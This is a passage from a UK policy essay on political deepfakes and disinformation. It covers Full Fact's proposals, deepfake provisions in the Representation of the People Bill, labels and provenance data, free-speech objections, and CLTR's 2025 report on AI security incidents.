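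That answer would be easier to accept if the processes were public. When a fake recording appears two days before a vote, officials can lose most of the time available working out whether they may speak about it and who should do so. Voters also have more reason to trust a warning if the test for issuing one was fixed before anyone knew which party it would help. One drawback of a published threshold is that an official warning can bring a fake to people who would never have seen it, but the panel can weigh that risk and stay silent.

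Full Fact's 2026 proposals go further than a protocol, with a national framework that sets thresholds for escalating an information incident and a statutory Information Resilience Unit to maintain it, run exercises and review what went wrong. The unit would do for false information much of what Shaffer Shane wanted DSIT to do for AI incidents. It would also deal with falsehoods made without AI, which is sensible because officials often cannot tell in the first hours how a recording was made.

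In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 9% of people trusted political parties to provide accurate information, and 86% distrusted them. Government department websites were the only source in the poll that at least as many people trusted as distrusted. This is mildly encouraging for a Canadian-style panel of officials, though people who trust a government website for passport information may not trust it about a recording of the prime minister's opponent.

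### Deepfakes and the elections bill

The main opportunity to change the law has been the Representation of the People Bill. The government introduced it on 12 February 2026, the Commons passed it on 2 September, and it reached the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). By late November peers were considering amendments at committee stage, so the bill's text could still change.

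The Bill's best-known measure lowers the voting age to 16. It also strengthens the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers and extends the rule that digital campaign material must carry an imprint naming whoever is behind it. Chris Morris, the chief executive of Full Fact, told MPs in March that the Bill "falls significantly short of its original aims". Full Fact noted in a separate briefing that it had no provision on political deepfakes. The imprint rule helps voters identify open campaigners, but anonymous forgers will ignore it.

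In the autumn of 2025, a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, announcing that he was defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him that it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. He could have sued for defamation, but that is expensive, and difficult when the account is anonymous. There also appear to have been no prosecutions for malicious communications over political deepfakes. Freeman argued in his speech on the Bill that the law should protect everyone, not only politicians, from having their identity stolen (Parallel Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*).

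In April 2025 the Electoral Commission made a narrower proposal, that the existing offence of making false statements about a candidate should expressly cover digitally manipulated material. A month later the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining the safety of candidates, recommended that the government consider extending the offence beyond statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Full Fact also wanted the offence added to those that platforms must look for under the Online Safety Act, and wanted campaigners to mark any material in which they had manipulated a politician's voice or image.

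The Commission's change would be useful during a campaign, but it would not have helped Freeman, who was not a candidate at the time. It would also not cover many of the fakes that British voters have seen. PoliticsHome described videos, often using altered footage of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, which claimed that the UK would have a 32-hour working week or that people must tell the government about certain cash withdrawals. These are lies about policy, and an offence broad enough to cover them would bring the courts close to judging ordinary political argument, unless it were limited to fabricated speech, where the courts would only have to decide whether the person said the words.

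In the Lords on 30 November, several peers asked for a ban on deepfakes of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, mentioned a fake video from Ireland's October 2025 presidential election that appeared to show Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, withdrawing from the race. Mortimer reported that the government refused the ban, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online.

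This is a good argument against making platforms remove every deepfake automatically, since their software would miss some fakes and delete some genuine footage, but it is a much weaker argument against a criminal offence. A court could decide whether Connolly withdrew without using a detector, by hearing from her, looking at the original footage and examining the suspect's computer. Prosecutors would still struggle to find anonymous forgers, and a conviction months later would not undo the harm to an election, so an offence would work mainly by deterring people who can be traced, including party activists.

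Lord Doyle's proposal, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services, such as YouTube and smart speakers, with Ofcom enforcing it. The ban would not depend on detecting fakes, because it would keep all paid political adverts off those services, including honest ones as well as fakes like the Talarico monologue. It would not affect unpaid posts, through which the fake recordings of Starmer and Khan spread. Peers had not yet considered the amendment in late November.

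### Labels and provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. A watermark is a signal in AI output that lets software recognise that output later. UK law has no general requirement for either. In June 2024 guidance, the Electoral Commission asked campaigners to label AI-generated material, and in January 2025 it suggested that platforms should require labels on AI-modified content during election periods. Full Fact now wants the law to require large platforms, search engines and AI systems to use consistent labels that work across services.

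In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester asked whether the government was pressing other countries for common standards on provenance, ahead of UN talks in Geneva, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes* (2026). He said a deepfake made in one country can inflame communities in another within hours. British rules alone would do little to restrain people who make deepfakes abroad.

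Voters would probably welcome labels on AI-generated content. In the March poll, only 3% said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. But labels work best when the people making the content don't want to deceive. A forger can choose a model that adds no watermark, or remove the provenance data by filming the screen with a phone. If most honest AI content carried a label, some voters might take an unlabelled fake as real. Labelling genuine material is more promising. If parties and broadcasters routinely attached provenance data to their own footage, a journalist could check a disputed clip against the original in minutes.

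### The free-speech objection

One objection to any of these measures that requires officials to monitor what people post is that the state will end up discouraging lawful speech. This worry has a factual basis in Britain, where the government's monitoring team once kept records of lawful criticism. A government can also affect speech without issuing orders, because platforms have an obvious reason to agree to requests from the people who regulate them.

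Jankowicz has faced this charge herself. In 2022 she was appointed to lead the Disinformation Governance Board, a new body in the US Department of Homeland Security, and within hours of its launch critics were calling it a "Ministry of Truth". She told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it had no operational authority, no budget and no other full-time staff. She also rejected the claim that a research project had censored 22 million tweets about the 2020 American election. The researchers had tracked that many but identified only 2,890 as breaking Twitter's rules, and Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those.

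The figures disprove the claim about mass censorship. They also show that Twitter acted on roughly a thousand posts, and whether that was proper depends on the content of those posts. The figures concern private researchers, who have their own free-speech rights, so the question of what a government team should be allowed to do remains open.

Jankowicz wants freedom of speech and openness to remain central to any response, and much of what she recommended to the committee involves no monitoring of British citizens: funding the BBC's international journalism, teaching people to assess what they read, and imposing consequences on foreign governments that run covert campaigns. Disclosure would be the most convincing reply to the objection to the remaining monitoring. Critics now mostly have to rely on ministers' assurances that the team keeps to foreign operations and threats to safety. They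 could check this if the government published how many posts it had flagged to platforms, why, and with what result, and let someone independent inspect the records.

### CLTR's 2025 report on AI security incidents

CLTR returned to emergencies in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025. According to TIME, CLTR argued that the government lacked the powers to deal with an AI-enabled disaster, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* says that CLTR wanted the planned AI bill to make companies report serious incidents, and to let ministers demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis. Compulsory reporting would go well beyond the pilot database that Shaffer Shane had suggested a year earlier. The government had not yet announced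 the bill's scope or a date for consulting on it.
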